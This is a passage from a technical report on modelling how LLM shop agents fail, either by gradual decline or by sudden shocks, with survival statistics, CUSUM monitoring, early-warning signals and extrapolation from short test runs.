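| Standard deviation | 25 days | 100 days |
| Period containing the middle 90% of failures | day 65 to day 146 | day 5 to day 298 |
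| Still open after day 50 | 99.7% | 61% |
| Still open after day 100 | 45% | 37% |
| Still open after day 150 | 4% | 22% |
| Still open after day 200 | 0.1% | 13% |
| Average further life of a shop open on day 100 | 22 days | 100 days |

An owner who knows only that these agents last 100 days on average can't tell how likely a new shop is to survive its first two months. It almost certainly will if the danger is a slow loss of cash, but if shocks strike at a constant rate, nearly half of the shops will have closed by then.

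A shop that has avoided shocks for 100 days has the same hazard as a new one, but the cash-losing shop's hazard rises with age, from less than 0.1% a day on day 50 to about 3.5% on day 100 and about 7% on day 200. It eventually levels off because the shops still open by then are the lucky ones. Aalen and Gjessing's *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (2001) gives its long-run value as (d/σ)²/2, which is 8% a day here.

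A shop exposed to both dangers would last about 62 days on average. Cash would run out first in 38% of cases, and a shock would come first in the rest. Removing either danger would raise the average to 100 days, but an owner who needs the shop to survive a 60-day season would do better to prevent the shocks.

### When decline makes shocks worse

So far the shocks have ignored the state of the shop. In many machines they don't, as with the hydraulic parts mentioned earlier that can jam on their own wear debris. Fan, Zeng and colleagues, in *Modeling dependent competing failure processes with degradation-shock dependence*, study one such part, a sliding spool that controls the flow of oil. A particle about as wide as the gap around the spool jams it at once, smaller particles build up until they jam it, and larger ones can't get in. The model makes the shock rate depend on wear:

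shock rate = base rate + γ × wear.

When γ is zero, wear and shocks are independent. In an artificial case study with γ set to zero, the survival curve fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply after about 11 hours of use, when many spools reached their wear limit. With a moderate γ, the sharp drop largely disappeared because spools were already jamming before they wore out. A smooth survival curve therefore doesn't show that wear is harmless.

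For a shop agent, the wear could be the number of out-of-date entries in its notes. Suppose the hazard of ruin starts at zero and rises by about 0.016 percentage points a day as entries go out of date. These shops also last 100 days on average, with a standard deviation of 52 days, and the middle 90% of failures fall between day 26 and day 195. The fall could still be abrupt, since daily profit might stay normal until the day of ruin. A joint model can represent this case by linking the hazard to the accuracy of the notes instead of to profit.

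Decline can also make each shock more damaging without making shocks more frequent. Suppose a shop has a 5% chance each day of a late delivery, and the cost of a late delivery follows an exponential distribution with an average of $60. The less cash the shop has left, the more likely it is that a late delivery will cost more than that.

| Cash above the limit | Chance that one late delivery ruins the shop | Daily risk of ruin from late deliveries |
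|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| $200 | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| $100 | 19% | 0.9% |
| $50 | 43% | 2.2% |

The supplier is equally unreliable in every row. An owner who reviewed only the final week would blame the late delivery, although the shop would probably have survived the same delay two months earlier.

A shock can also change how fast an agent declines, as when a confusing email leaves a wrong price in its notes. In *Reliability Analysis of Systems Subject To Mutually Dependent Competing Failure Processes* (2019), a moderately large shock changes how fast the system wears. If the wrong price doubled a shop's loss from $4 to $8 a day from day 30 onwards, the $280 left would last 35 more days and the shop would fail around day 65 instead of day 100. The failure would be the end of a decline, but most of that decline would trace back to one bad entry.

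A shock's effect can also fade. Lemoine and Wenocur describe models in which each shock puts stress on a system and the stress then fades, as the risk of death does after a heart attack. A confusing email might endanger an agent only until newer messages push it out of view. Failures would then cluster in the days after such emails, and an agent that got through those days would be as safe as before.

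### Three ways for a shop to close

Three invented shops show how the models apply to agents. The first loses $4 a day for months and closes when its cash reaches the limit. Sales on its last day are slightly weak, as they were on dozens of other days. Searching the log for the event that caused the closure would be a waste of time, because any slow day could have been the last.

The second shop has plenty of cash and accurate notes. Its agent misreads a delivery email, much as the early vending-machine agents did, decides that the business has been shut down, and stops trading. This is a separate shock. But if the operator counts only bankruptcy as failure, as several of the business simulations do, the record will look like the end of a decline, because the daily fee takes months to use up the cash.

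The agent in the third shop relies on its old note that the main supplier delivers in two days. Deliveries now take a week, but the shop has kept selling from stock, so its profit looks normal. When one delivery slips to ten days, the agent treats the order as lost and spends its remaining cash on replacements from an expensive supplier. Both orders arrive, and the shop can't pay its rent. With an accurate note, the agent would have waited and lost a few days of sales.

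### What to record

Lemoine and Wenocur argue that a system's state when it fails usually contains most of the relevant information about its risk of fatal shocks, regardless of when it fails. To apply this to an agent, the operator would need its cash, stock, recent tool calls and notes from just before the failure. The operator would also need to check the notes against the facts, since a long notebook can be full of outdated entries.

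Failed shops need to be compared with shops that were still open at the same age. If 30 of 40 failed shops had stale notes, that would be evidence that stale notes contribute to failure only if fewer than three quarters of the open shops had them.

The operator also needs to record the shocks that shops survived. If shops with stale notes have late deliveries twice as often, perhaps because they order at the wrong time, then decline makes shocks more frequent. If late deliveries are equally common in all shops but ruin more of those with stale notes, then decline makes each shock more damaging. Better ordering would help with the first problem, and a cash reserve or a rule to check before reordering would help with the second. Singpurwalla (1995), in *Survival in Dynamic Environments*, suggests that life tests should monitor the item's surroundings as well as the item. For a shop, this means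 logging late deliveries, price rises and strange emails even when they do no harm.

Calendar days may be the wrong unit for timing failures. Lee and Whitmore recommend measuring time in whatever units cause the wear, such as a car's mileage, or a weighted sum of its mileage and age. If each delivery carries a 2% risk of a fatal misunderstanding, a shop with a delivery every other day faces a risk of about 1% a day, while one with weekly deliveries faces about 0.3%. Their failure times would look the same if counted in deliveries, though very different in days. Slow damage to an agent's memory might instead depend on how many times the program has summarised its history.

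In *A comparison of degradation and failure-time analysis methods*, Lu, Meeker and Escobar (1996) found that measurements of the decline give more precise estimates of failure times than the failure times alone, except in extreme cases. This holds at least when failure is defined as the decline reaching a set limit.

In a simulation, an operator can also save a copy of the agent and its shop the day before the failure and run it again with one thing changed. Each version must be run many times, because the model may reply differently each time. This test is impossible with most machines. When one cause ends a machine's life, the engineer generally can't see when another cause would have ended it, and Lee and Whitmore caution that even a repaired machine may not continue on its old course.

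| Evidence | End of a decline | Separate shock | Decline that makes shocks fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State just before failure | Cash near the limit | Like that of shops still open | Worse than in shops still open, but short of the limit |
| Rerun without the suspected event | Fails soon anyway | Usually carries on | Usually carries on until a similar event |
| Rerun with the event but corrected notes | Fails soon anyway | Fails about as often | Usually survives |

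The last row is the most useful for telling the second shop from the third. A real shop can't repeat the test exactly, because its customers and suppliers can't go back a day, but an operator could give a copy of the agent the same emails in a simulated shop.

### When the evidence can't decide

Failure dates alone can distinguish between simple explanations after fairly few failures. If the operator had to choose between only the two groups in the earlier table, and cash loss were the true cause, five failures would typically favour cash loss by odds of more than 100 to 1. Reaching the same odds for the stale-notes shops against constant shocks would take about 16 failures. But an operator rarely knows in advance that only two explanations are possible.

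A hidden decline can produce exactly the same pattern of failure dates as random shocks. Aalen and Gjessing show that a drifting random walk has a constant hazard if its starting points follow a certain distribution. Suppose every shop loses $1.41 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and the shops' starting cash follows that distribution with an average of $141. Each day, 1% of the surviving shops go bankrupt, and the average shop lasts 100 days. No number of failure dates could distinguish these shops from steady ones hit by random shocks, but a few weeks of cash balances for each shop would probably be enough.

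The same problem affects rising hazards. Lemoine and Wenocur show that several standard failure-time distributions can come from steadily growing wear combined with a shock rate that depends on the wear. They acknowledge that their division of each distribution between wear and shocks is somewhat arbitrary, and in applications they want a measurable quantity to represent wear.

At the most general level, the distinction is partly a matter of description. *On competing risk and degradation processes* treats accumulated hazard as degradation that ends in failure when it reaches a random limit. Under a 1% daily risk, the accumulated hazard grows by about 0.01 a day, and the shop fails when the total reaches an unseen limit. This is mathematically sound, but it doesn't help an operator decide what to inspect because, unlike cash, accumulated hazard can't be measured in a single shop.

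Recording the cause of each failure helps, but it isn't enough to show whether the causes are linked. Any pattern of failure dates and causes that linked risks produce could also come from some set of independent risks. The operator needs readings from before the failures, or reruns, to distinguish linked risks from independent ones.

Even good records show only what the operator chose to log. Aalen and Gjessing argue that, apart from pure accidents, some process usually leads up to a failure. An agent that suddenly decides its business is closed may have misread one email that morning, or it may have been adding small misunderstandings to its notes for a month. If the operator logged only sales figures and tool calls, both cases would look like shocks. Saved copies of the notes could show the misunderstandings accumulating.

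## How much warning does each pattern give?

An operator who tracks the right measure can get weeks of warning before gradual degradation brings output down to a set limit. Abrupt collapse gives much less warning. Monitors can often catch a looping or stopped agent soon after the trouble starts, but few sound an alarm beforehand. If a random shock causes the collapse, there may be no earlier sign.

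### Warning and detection

An alarm is a warning if it comes before a failure begins and a detection if it comes after, so its classification depends on how failure is defined. An alarm that goes off when a shop's daily profit falls to $15 is a warning if failure means a fall to $10, but a detection if failure means any fall below normal.

The usual scores for monitors hide this difference, as *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows. The team studied three small open models that sometimes repeat themselves until they reach a length limit of 4,096 tokens. They marked where each loop began, then set every monitor to raise false alarms on about 5% of healthy replies. A rule that flagged any reply reaching the limit separated looping replies from healthy ones almost perfectly, but it could fire only at the last token, typically about 3,000 tokens or more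 after the loop began.

The table shows how often a monitor's first alarm came before the loop, among the looping replies it flagged.

| Monitor | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Best rule that looks for repeated text | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 66% | 59% | 26% |

Rules that look for repetition hardly beat random alarms, because text has to repeat before a rule can detect it. The probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values as it writes, did better on two models. Its median first alarm came 172 tokens before the start of the loop on Apertus and 137 tokens before on Llama, but 108 tokens after on Mistral. A model can write the tokens between an early alarm and the loop in seconds, so a program could step in but a person could not. The share of early alarms fell to 20% for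 Llama and 12% for Mistral on types of prompt missing from the training data.

### Adding up small shortfalls

A shop that earns slightly less than usual looks normal on any single day, but the shortfalls add up. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of them:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with S₀ = 0.

Here xₜ is the shortfall on day *t*, measured in standard deviations of normal daily profit. The allowance *k* is a daily shortfall small enough to ignore. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit *h*. The total can't go below zero, so a good month can't offset a later decline.

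This example measures profit in units of one standard deviation of daily profit, uses an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, and ignores noise. If profit suddenly drops by 3 units, the total grows by 2.5 a day and reaches the limit on day 2, when the shop has lost 6 units. If profit instead falls by a further 0.02 units each day, the total stays at zero for 25 days because the shortfall is within the allowance. It then grows by 0.02 on day 26, 0.04 on day 27 and so on, and reaches the limit on day 47, when the shop has lost about 22.6 units.

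For a shop that normally earns $20 a day with a standard deviation of $5, a sudden drop costs $30 before the alarm and a slow slide costs $113. But when the alarm for the slide goes off, the shop is still earning $15.30 a day. At that rate of decline, profit wouldn't reach a $10 floor until day 100, so the operator has 53 days' warning. The sudden drop takes profit to $5 at once, so it is already below the floor when the alarm goes off.

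Operators could also chart a moving average or set a limit on single days. In the table, each method triggers an alarm at three standard errors below normal.

| Chart | Sudden drop of 3 | Slide of 0.02 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | day 2, loss of 6 | day 47, loss of 22.6 |
| 7-day average | day 3, loss of 9 | day 60, loss of 36.6 |
| 30-day average | day 6, loss of 18 | day 42, loss of 18.1 |
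| Single days | day 1, loss of 3 | day 150, loss of 226.5 |

The 30-day average catches the slide a little sooner than the CUSUM but takes three times as long to catch the drop. The limit on single days catches a drop quickly but is nearly useless for a slide. Small differences in the table mean little, because the charts don't have exactly the same rate of false alarms. A CUSUM with these settings gives a false alarm about every 930 days if the noise follows a bell curve, so the owner of 100 steady shops would get one about every nine days. A higher limit would make false alarms rarer but delay real ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off as basic to monitoring language models.

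*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a CUSUM monitor, which predicted each of an agent's steps from the earlier ones and kept a running total of its prediction errors. Dubey compared it with a detector that judged each step separately, using 1,002 runs with a planted failure. The CUSUM monitor caught 9 percentage points more of the failures when at most three steps followed the failure, and 40 points more when at least nine did. The CUSUM monitor needs time to gather evidence, but failing runs often end too soon. In another team's collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and neither detector caught any of those.

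Dubey also found that every monitor that looked for surprising steps missed a slow drift away from the goal, because each step closely resembled the last. A chart that compares today's profit with a fixed baseline avoids this problem, but one that keeps updating its baseline from recent weeks would not.

### A chart needs a normal period

Some agents decline too early for anyone to measure their normal performance. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), three older models kept track of budgets, stock and similar records over 100 turns, with a question at every turn. When the models saw the full transcript, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. This happened even when the questions stayed easy. A baseline taken from the first 20 turns would have included most of the decline.

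Şenol's main monitor used a 20-turn moving average and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't give an alarm before turn 40, six turns after the first planned change in difficulty.

Şenol also tested warning signs that don't require knowing the right answer, such as whether the model's replies to the same question agreed with each other. None was reliable. As GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, it made the same mistakes more consistently, so the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

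Using a baseline from another agent doesn't work either. Dubey calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model on the same tasks, where it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), classic CUSUM methods often assume that normal data follow a known or simple distribution, which is impractical for the text that generative models produce. Daily sales are easier to handle, but an operator who changes the model should still start a new chart.

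The number of readings matters as well. Suppose a monitor tracks right and wrong answers. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy, δ, that it can reliably detect:

δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW).

The monitor averages the latest *W* answers from each of *m* runs. σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop, and the two *z* values set the false-alarm rate and the chance of detection. For an agent that is normally right 80% of the time, with 20 answers per run, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable drop is about 24 percentage points with one run, 10 with six and 5 with 18. These figures assume the monitor checks only once. If it checks at 67 successive turns, the smallest detectable drop with one run rises to about 38 points.

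Combining runs makes a shared decline easier to detect, for example after a change of model, but it does little to reveal a collapse in one run. If one of 18 shops stops giving any right answers, the average falls by only about 4 points. An operator with many shops should therefore chart them together to detect gradual degradation and set a separate alarm on each one to detect collapse.

### Predicting when a conversation will go wrong

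Some monitors estimate the hazard directly. *Time-To-Inconsistency* fits survival models to 36,951 turns of conversation with nine language models. Each conversation starts with a question the model has answered correctly, followed by up to eight scripted messages meant to change its answer, for example by claiming that experts disagree. The first inconsistent answer counts as the failure.

The researchers measured how much each user message differed in meaning from the one before. Sudden shifts were associated with a much higher hazard of failure. For GPT-4o, the hazard was about 4.7 times as high for each one-unit increase in the shift on their scale. But a larger sum of the shifts over the conversation seemed protective, with the expected time to failure 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. The researchers suggest that models adapt to a conversation as it develops.

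The protective effect is doubtful, because the total grows with each turn a conversation survives. A conversation that lasts eight messages adds up seven shifts, while one that fails at the second has only one, so a high total can be a result of survival rather than a cause. One of the study's models avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, and it also shows a lower hazard. But the conversations that had already survived large shifts may have been the sturdier ones. Contrary to a protective effect, the paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for accumulated shift failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with about 8 for the low-risk group.

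All of these shifts are in the user's messages, which the researchers wrote, so the study is better evidence about outside shocks than about an agent whose own work is declining. In a shop, the equivalent would be a customer suddenly changing the subject.

The researchers turned one of their survival models into a monitor. At each turn it estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns, given none so far:

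1 − S(t + 2)/S(t).

In 140 test conversations, the rule gave a warning in 76% of the 88 that failed, with a median lead of two turns, and a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that stayed consistent. A simpler rule that used only the shifts gave warnings in 62% of the failed conversations and false alarms in 32% of the consistent ones.

About 87% of the conversations with a warning went on to fail, but so did 63% of all test conversations. If only 5% of an operator's runs fail, about 17% of the same monitor's warnings would be correct. The researchers also tested the monitor on finished conversations, so it would do worse in live use if its totals included any messages sent after the warning.

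### Monitors for agents

The best time to watch an agent closely depends on the model. In the waiting game that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, the hazard was nearly constant for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. It was highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B, and it had a second peak later for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. An operator could watch less closely after the first few steps with some of these models but not with others.

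The agents' explanations rarely gave warning of failure. The researchers found statements in favour of both waiting and claiming the reward in 0.8% of early failures and 2.8% of late ones, so an alarm based on such contradictions would miss more than 97% of the late failures. It would also come at the last moment, because the researchers examined only the text just before an agent claimed the reward. Explanations with more reasoning words, such as "because" and "however", contained slightly more contradictions, so an elaborate explanation is no evidence that an agent is reliable.

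Khan and Khan built a monitor called the Cognitive Companion. Every two steps, it asks a language model whether the agent is on track, looping, drifting or stuck, and gives the agent advice if needed. In initial sessions on a logical paradox, it cut repetition by 52% to 62% and used about 11% more computing time. Over six tasks, however, it had almost no average effect on repetition.

They also trained a probe to recognise trouble from the model's internal activity, using 35 examples that the Companion had labelled, only ten of which showed an agent in trouble.

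Khan and Khan recommend using such monitors on open-ended tasks and those prone to loops, and leaving them off for structured tasks, where the study found neutral or harmful effects. The evidence for this advice is thin, because each condition had only three runs of six steps and chance could explain most of the differences. On the two structured tasks, the Companion's effect on quality was −0.82 and +0.77 standard deviations, which average close to zero, but the paper reports an average of −0.29. Looping, drifting and being stuck are problems already under way, so the Companion mainly detects problems rather than predicting them.

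Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *PrefixGuard*. They trained a monitor on finished agent runs from four benchmarks, each run labelled only as a success or a failure. With thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, the monitor flagged 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Operators can choose how many steps ahead it looks. Looking further ahead gave earlier alarms, but on two benchmarks it could also catch fewer failures.

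De Negri and colleagues point out that this kind of test measures the time between an alarm and the end of a run, because nobody has marked where the failure began. An alarm for one of the early vending-machine agents could have come hundreds of messages before the run ended but well after the agent misread the delivery date.

### Signs before a tipping point

Some abrupt changes show signs in advance. If the conditions that keep a system stable weaken gradually, the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances until it tips into another state. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews experiments in which yeast cultures and other organisms recovered more slowly as they approached a collapse.

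Slower recovery also changes ordinary profit readings. Suppose a fraction φ of any deviation from normal profit remains the next day, and each day adds new random variation with standard deviation σ. The formulas in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) then give a time of −1/ln φ days for a disturbance to shrink to 37% of its size, a profit variance of σ²/(1 − φ²), and a correlation of φ between one day's profit and the next. The table uses a σ of $2.

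| Fraction remaining next day (φ) | Recovery time | Standard deviation of daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | $2.31 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 days | $3.33 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 days | $4.59 |
| 0.95 | 19.5 days | $6.41 |

Average profit is the same in every row, so a trend line would show no change. This resembles the earlier model, in which the agent's lapses grew longer while its output hardly changed.

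Warning signs such as longer lapses can take a lot of data to detect. An agent that has a lapse every 200 steps has about five in 1,000 steps. If its lapses become twice as long, an operator will often miss the change with only five lapses from before it and five from after, but 50 of each would make it fairly clear. Most operators would have to combine many runs of the same agent to get that many.

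*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated bee colonies do slow down before they collapse, but detecting this took longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have. In temperature records from real hives, the expected signs appeared but barely separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature separated them slightly better, but still not well. Shop owners should probably look at ordinary trends before trying more elaborate methods.

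Warning signs can also appear in one measure but not another. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) describes a model in which one variable slows down while the autocorrelation of another shows no slowing. An agent might likewise take longer to correct errors in its notes while its daily profit varies as usual. Warning time also shrinks as conditions change faster, according to *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021).

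### When a random shock causes the fall

A shock can end a run without any earlier slowing down. Boettiger and colleagues would not expect slowing down before some sudden shifts, such as those caused by a large outside disturbance or a chance event within the system. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) also says that the usual warning signs shouldn't be expected when a chance fluctuation causes the shift. If steady shops stop at random, their past profits won't show which one will stop next.

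The signs can also be misleading. Boettiger and colleagues describe systems in which variance and autocorrelation rise during a smooth change that never leads to a collapse, and others in which variance falls before a collapse. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, explain how variance can fall in this way. If the range of conditions in which a system is stable narrows, the system may return to normal faster, even though a smaller shock can push it out of that range. An operator who reacts to changes in either direction will cover both cases but get more false alarms.

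An operator gets more warning when a gradual decline makes shocks more dangerous, as when a shop with little cash left can't survive a late delivery. The owner can't predict when a delivery will be late but can see the cash running low. A forecast updated after each check, as in a joint model, can include this rising risk, though it can't predict the day of the collapse.

### What to watch for gradual degradation

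The best indicators, such as the restocking interval, measure the work that produces profit, because they can change before profit does. If an agent used to restock a popular drink every four days and now takes seven, it may be starting to neglect reordering. The interval suits a CUSUM chart, but slower sales would also lengthen it, so the operator should also record how much stock was left at each restock.

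Another is how long it has been since the agent last checked the facts behind its plans. A supplier's delivery time that the agent noted in January and never checked again is a risk in June. An old fact can still be correct, though, and an old figure can look recent if the agent copies it into a new note.

The agent's notes are therefore worth checking against the records. A program can compare the cash, stock and open orders they list with the bank balance and the database, then chart the number of mismatches. This would have exposed the startup agent in YC-Bench that stopped updating its notes. It also reveals consistent errors, which the measures of agreement in Şenol's study did not.

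Dubey tested two simple checks of this kind. One recalculated an agent's stated total from its tool results, and the other confirmed that the agent had made all the required tool calls. Together, the checks caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 successful runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of the successful runs. On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. However, these tasks all had a total to recalculate. A check against records also can't find a plausible error in the records themselves.

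The checks also helped agents recover. When Dubey returned failing agents to their last fact-gathering step and told them which check had failed, 45% recovered, compared with 16% of those that simply tried again. Preventing the false beliefs is better still. In Şenol's experiment, models given a verified summary of the current records instead of the transcript were 52 to 59 percentage points more accurate.

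### What to watch for abrupt collapse

Monitoring for collapse mostly aims to detect it quickly. An activity check measures the time since the agent last did something useful, such as placing an order or changing a price. Counting successful tool calls would have caught the stalled o3-mini agent in Vending-Bench, but it would miss an agent that only skips to the next day, because those calls also succeed. The operator should instead track the actions that keep the business running, and base the time limit on the longest gap between them in healthy runs.

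Loop detection checks for repeated tool calls, which the Meltdown Onset Point misses. According to Khan and Khan, common agent programs have simple safeguards. LangGraph stops after 25 steps by default, AutoGen can stop at a set number of tokens, and OpenHands checks for five signs that an agent is stuck. In Dubey's tests, a loop breaker ended all five looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

Stopping a loop late can still save a lot of money. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) reports that failed runs with a warning, often for a loop, used 47% to 64% of their tokens after the first warning, depending on task difficulty.

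Spending limits protect against the failures that other alarms miss, and they can also create a warning where there would have been none. An agent with $500 and no limit could lose everything in an afternoon, and an owner who checks weekly would find an empty account. With a limit of $50 a day, the same mistake would take at least ten days to empty the account, so the owner would check at least once in time to stop it. A fixed limit would also block some sensible large orders, which the owner would have to approve by hand.

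## How far can short runs be extrapolated under each pattern?

An operator who plans to run a shop agent for a year may have only a month or two of test runs. If output is declining, those runs can support a forecast for some time after they end, until different curves fitted to the same readings start to give different forecasts. If the danger is abrupt collapse, test runs can put an upper limit on the estimated risk only at the ages they reached. Estimates for later ages depend on an assumption about how the risk changes during a run, which researchers have disputed since 2025.

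### Extending a decline to its limit

NIST describes a simple method in which an engineer fits a straight line to each unit's readings and extends it to the failure level to project when the unit will fail. The engineer then analyses these projected failure times as if they were observed.

In NIST's example, a component fails when one of its properties has changed by 30%. In one unit, the property had changed by 0.87% after 200 hours and by 2.81% after 1,000 hours, when the test ended. A straight line from zero through the 200-hour reading reaches 30% at about 6,900 hours. A line from zero through the 1,000-hour reading reaches it at about 10,700 hours, which is more than ten times the length of the test.

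A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Clark and colleagues classify degradation paths as linear, concave or convex. Suppose a shop's daily profit falls from $20 to $17 over 30 days. The table shows four curves that pass through both points.

| Curve | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 100 | Falls to $15 | Falls to $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | $18.88 | $17 | $11.00 | −$1.67 | day 42 | day 64 |
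| Straight | $18.50 | $17 | $14.00 | $10.00 | day 50 | day 100 |
| Exponential (same percentage lost each day) | $18.44 | $17 | $14.45 | $11.63 | day 53 | day 128 |
| Levelling off at $12 | $18.32 | $17 | $15.13 | $13.67 | day 63 | never |

During the first 30 days, the curves are never more than about 55 cents apart, which daily noise of a few dollars would hide. They reach $15 at roughly the same time, but the earliest reaches $10 on day 64 and at least one never does. The operator has seen profit fall by $3, so the $15 forecast extends that decline by another $2 and the $10 forecast by another $7.

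Even if the operator knew that the path was straight, noise would add uncertainty. If daily noise is $3 and the best-fitting line happens to be correct, the 95% confidence interval for the fall to $10 runs from about day 53 to never after 30 days of readings. After 60 days, it narrows to between day 78 and day 155. These ranges apply to the observed shop, and a forecast for a new shop would be less certain because its rate of decline could differ.

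Straight-line extrapolation can overestimate how long a slowly failing agent will last. In the slow bankruptcy that Fan and colleagues traced in E-Commerce Bench, a line through the shops' total assets from 22 January to 1 April would have reached zero in early June, but the assets were almost gone by 1 May, partly because storage fees kept rising.

Knowing about the fees would have helped more than fitting the early figures more closely. NIST advises engineers to choose a model that has a theoretical justification or a record of success with the same kind of failure, and warns against extrapolating from fit alone. Fees that grow with unsold stock suggest that losses will accelerate. Losses might level off instead if an agent keeps forgetting details but can always look up current prices.

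Forecasts of AI progress have the same problem, although they compare successive models instead of following one run. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fitted four growth curves to the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and all four fitted equally well. One curve gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for when models will complete tasks that take a person 125 years, and another gave July 2028 to March 2032.

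### What twenty clean runs show

An operator can't use a trend line to predict when an abrupt collapse will happen, so they have to estimate the risk from the number of failures and the total time tested.

Suppose 20 shops each run for 100 days without a collapse, which makes 2,000 run-days. If the hazard is a constant λ per day, the chance of seeing no failures is exp(−2,000λ). This falls to 5% when λ is 3.00/2,000, or 0.15% a day, so the data are compatible with any hazard up to that level at 95% confidence. At 0.15% a day, only

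exp(−365 × 0.0015) = 58%

of shops would survive a year. A single failure in the same 2,000 run-days would raise the limit to about 0.24% a day and lower the one-year figure to 42%.

These limits are pessimistic, and the agent may be much better. *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice*, a guide from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, warns that the limit from a test without failures can be too pessimistic to inform a decision. It recommends Bayesian methods, which combine the test results with earlier evidence.

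In NIST's version, the engineer adds up the failures and running time from old and new tests. If an earlier version of the shop agent had one failure in 6,000 run-days, adding the 2,000 failure-free ones would lower the limit to about 0.04% a day and raise one-year survival to at least 87%. The improvement comes almost entirely from the old data, so it is justified only if the new version fails about as often as the old one, which an operator who has just changed the model has little reason to assume.

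NIST notes that under a constant hazard, ten machines running for 100 hours each provide as much evidence as one running for 1,000. Under that assumption, an operator would need about 21,300 run-days without a failure, such as 214 runs of 100 days, to show that at least 95% of shops survive a year. Showing the same thing without any assumption about the hazard would take 59 failure-free runs of a full year. Assuming a constant hazard therefore lets the operator finish sooner but barely reduces the total testing.

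### A hazard that starts on day 101

Suppose the hazard is zero until day 100 and 1% a day after that. All 20 test runs will be clean, but only about 7% of shops will survive the year. Adding more short runs makes the error worse. After 2,000 clean runs of 100 days, the constant-hazard formula would give a survival rate of at least 99.5%, while the true rate would still be about 7%.

A hazard could plausibly start late in a run, for example when the agent faces its first annual tax return, when its notes file outgrows its limit, or when a price has more old versions than its memory search can handle.

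The hazard could also change gradually. The Weibull curve is a standard way to describe this:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the run if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The table applies different values of *k* to the same 20 clean runs.

| Hazard during a run | Lowest one-year survival that the clean runs allow |
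|---|---|
| Falls (*k* = 0.6) | 72% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 58% |
| Rises in proportion to age (*k* = 2) | 14% |
| Zero until day 100, then unknown | 0% |

Runs without failures can't show which row applies. According to NIST, estimating the shape usually takes at least ten failures with exact times, and estimates from fewer than five are often very inaccurate. Published data on other agents are ambiguous about whether the hazard tends to rise or fall, so they don't resolve the question for an operator who lacks those failures.

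### From a half-life to a falling hazard

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed results from METR's tests of agents on 170 software, cybersecurity, machine learning and reasoning tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and reports each model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, which gives it a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

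The half-life is measured in minutes of human work, not the agent's running time, so a half-life of one hour doesn't mean that a shop agent will last an hour.

The half-life model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR (2026) says its error bars have typically been about a factor of two in each direction. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision, so a half-life measured on one kind of work may not apply to another.

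People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, it would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found values of *k* below 1 for every model, meaning that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this as evidence against the half-life model. For most AI models, *k* was about 0.6 and changed little over the years. For people, it was about 0.37.

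The table shows what each view implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task with 90% success | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

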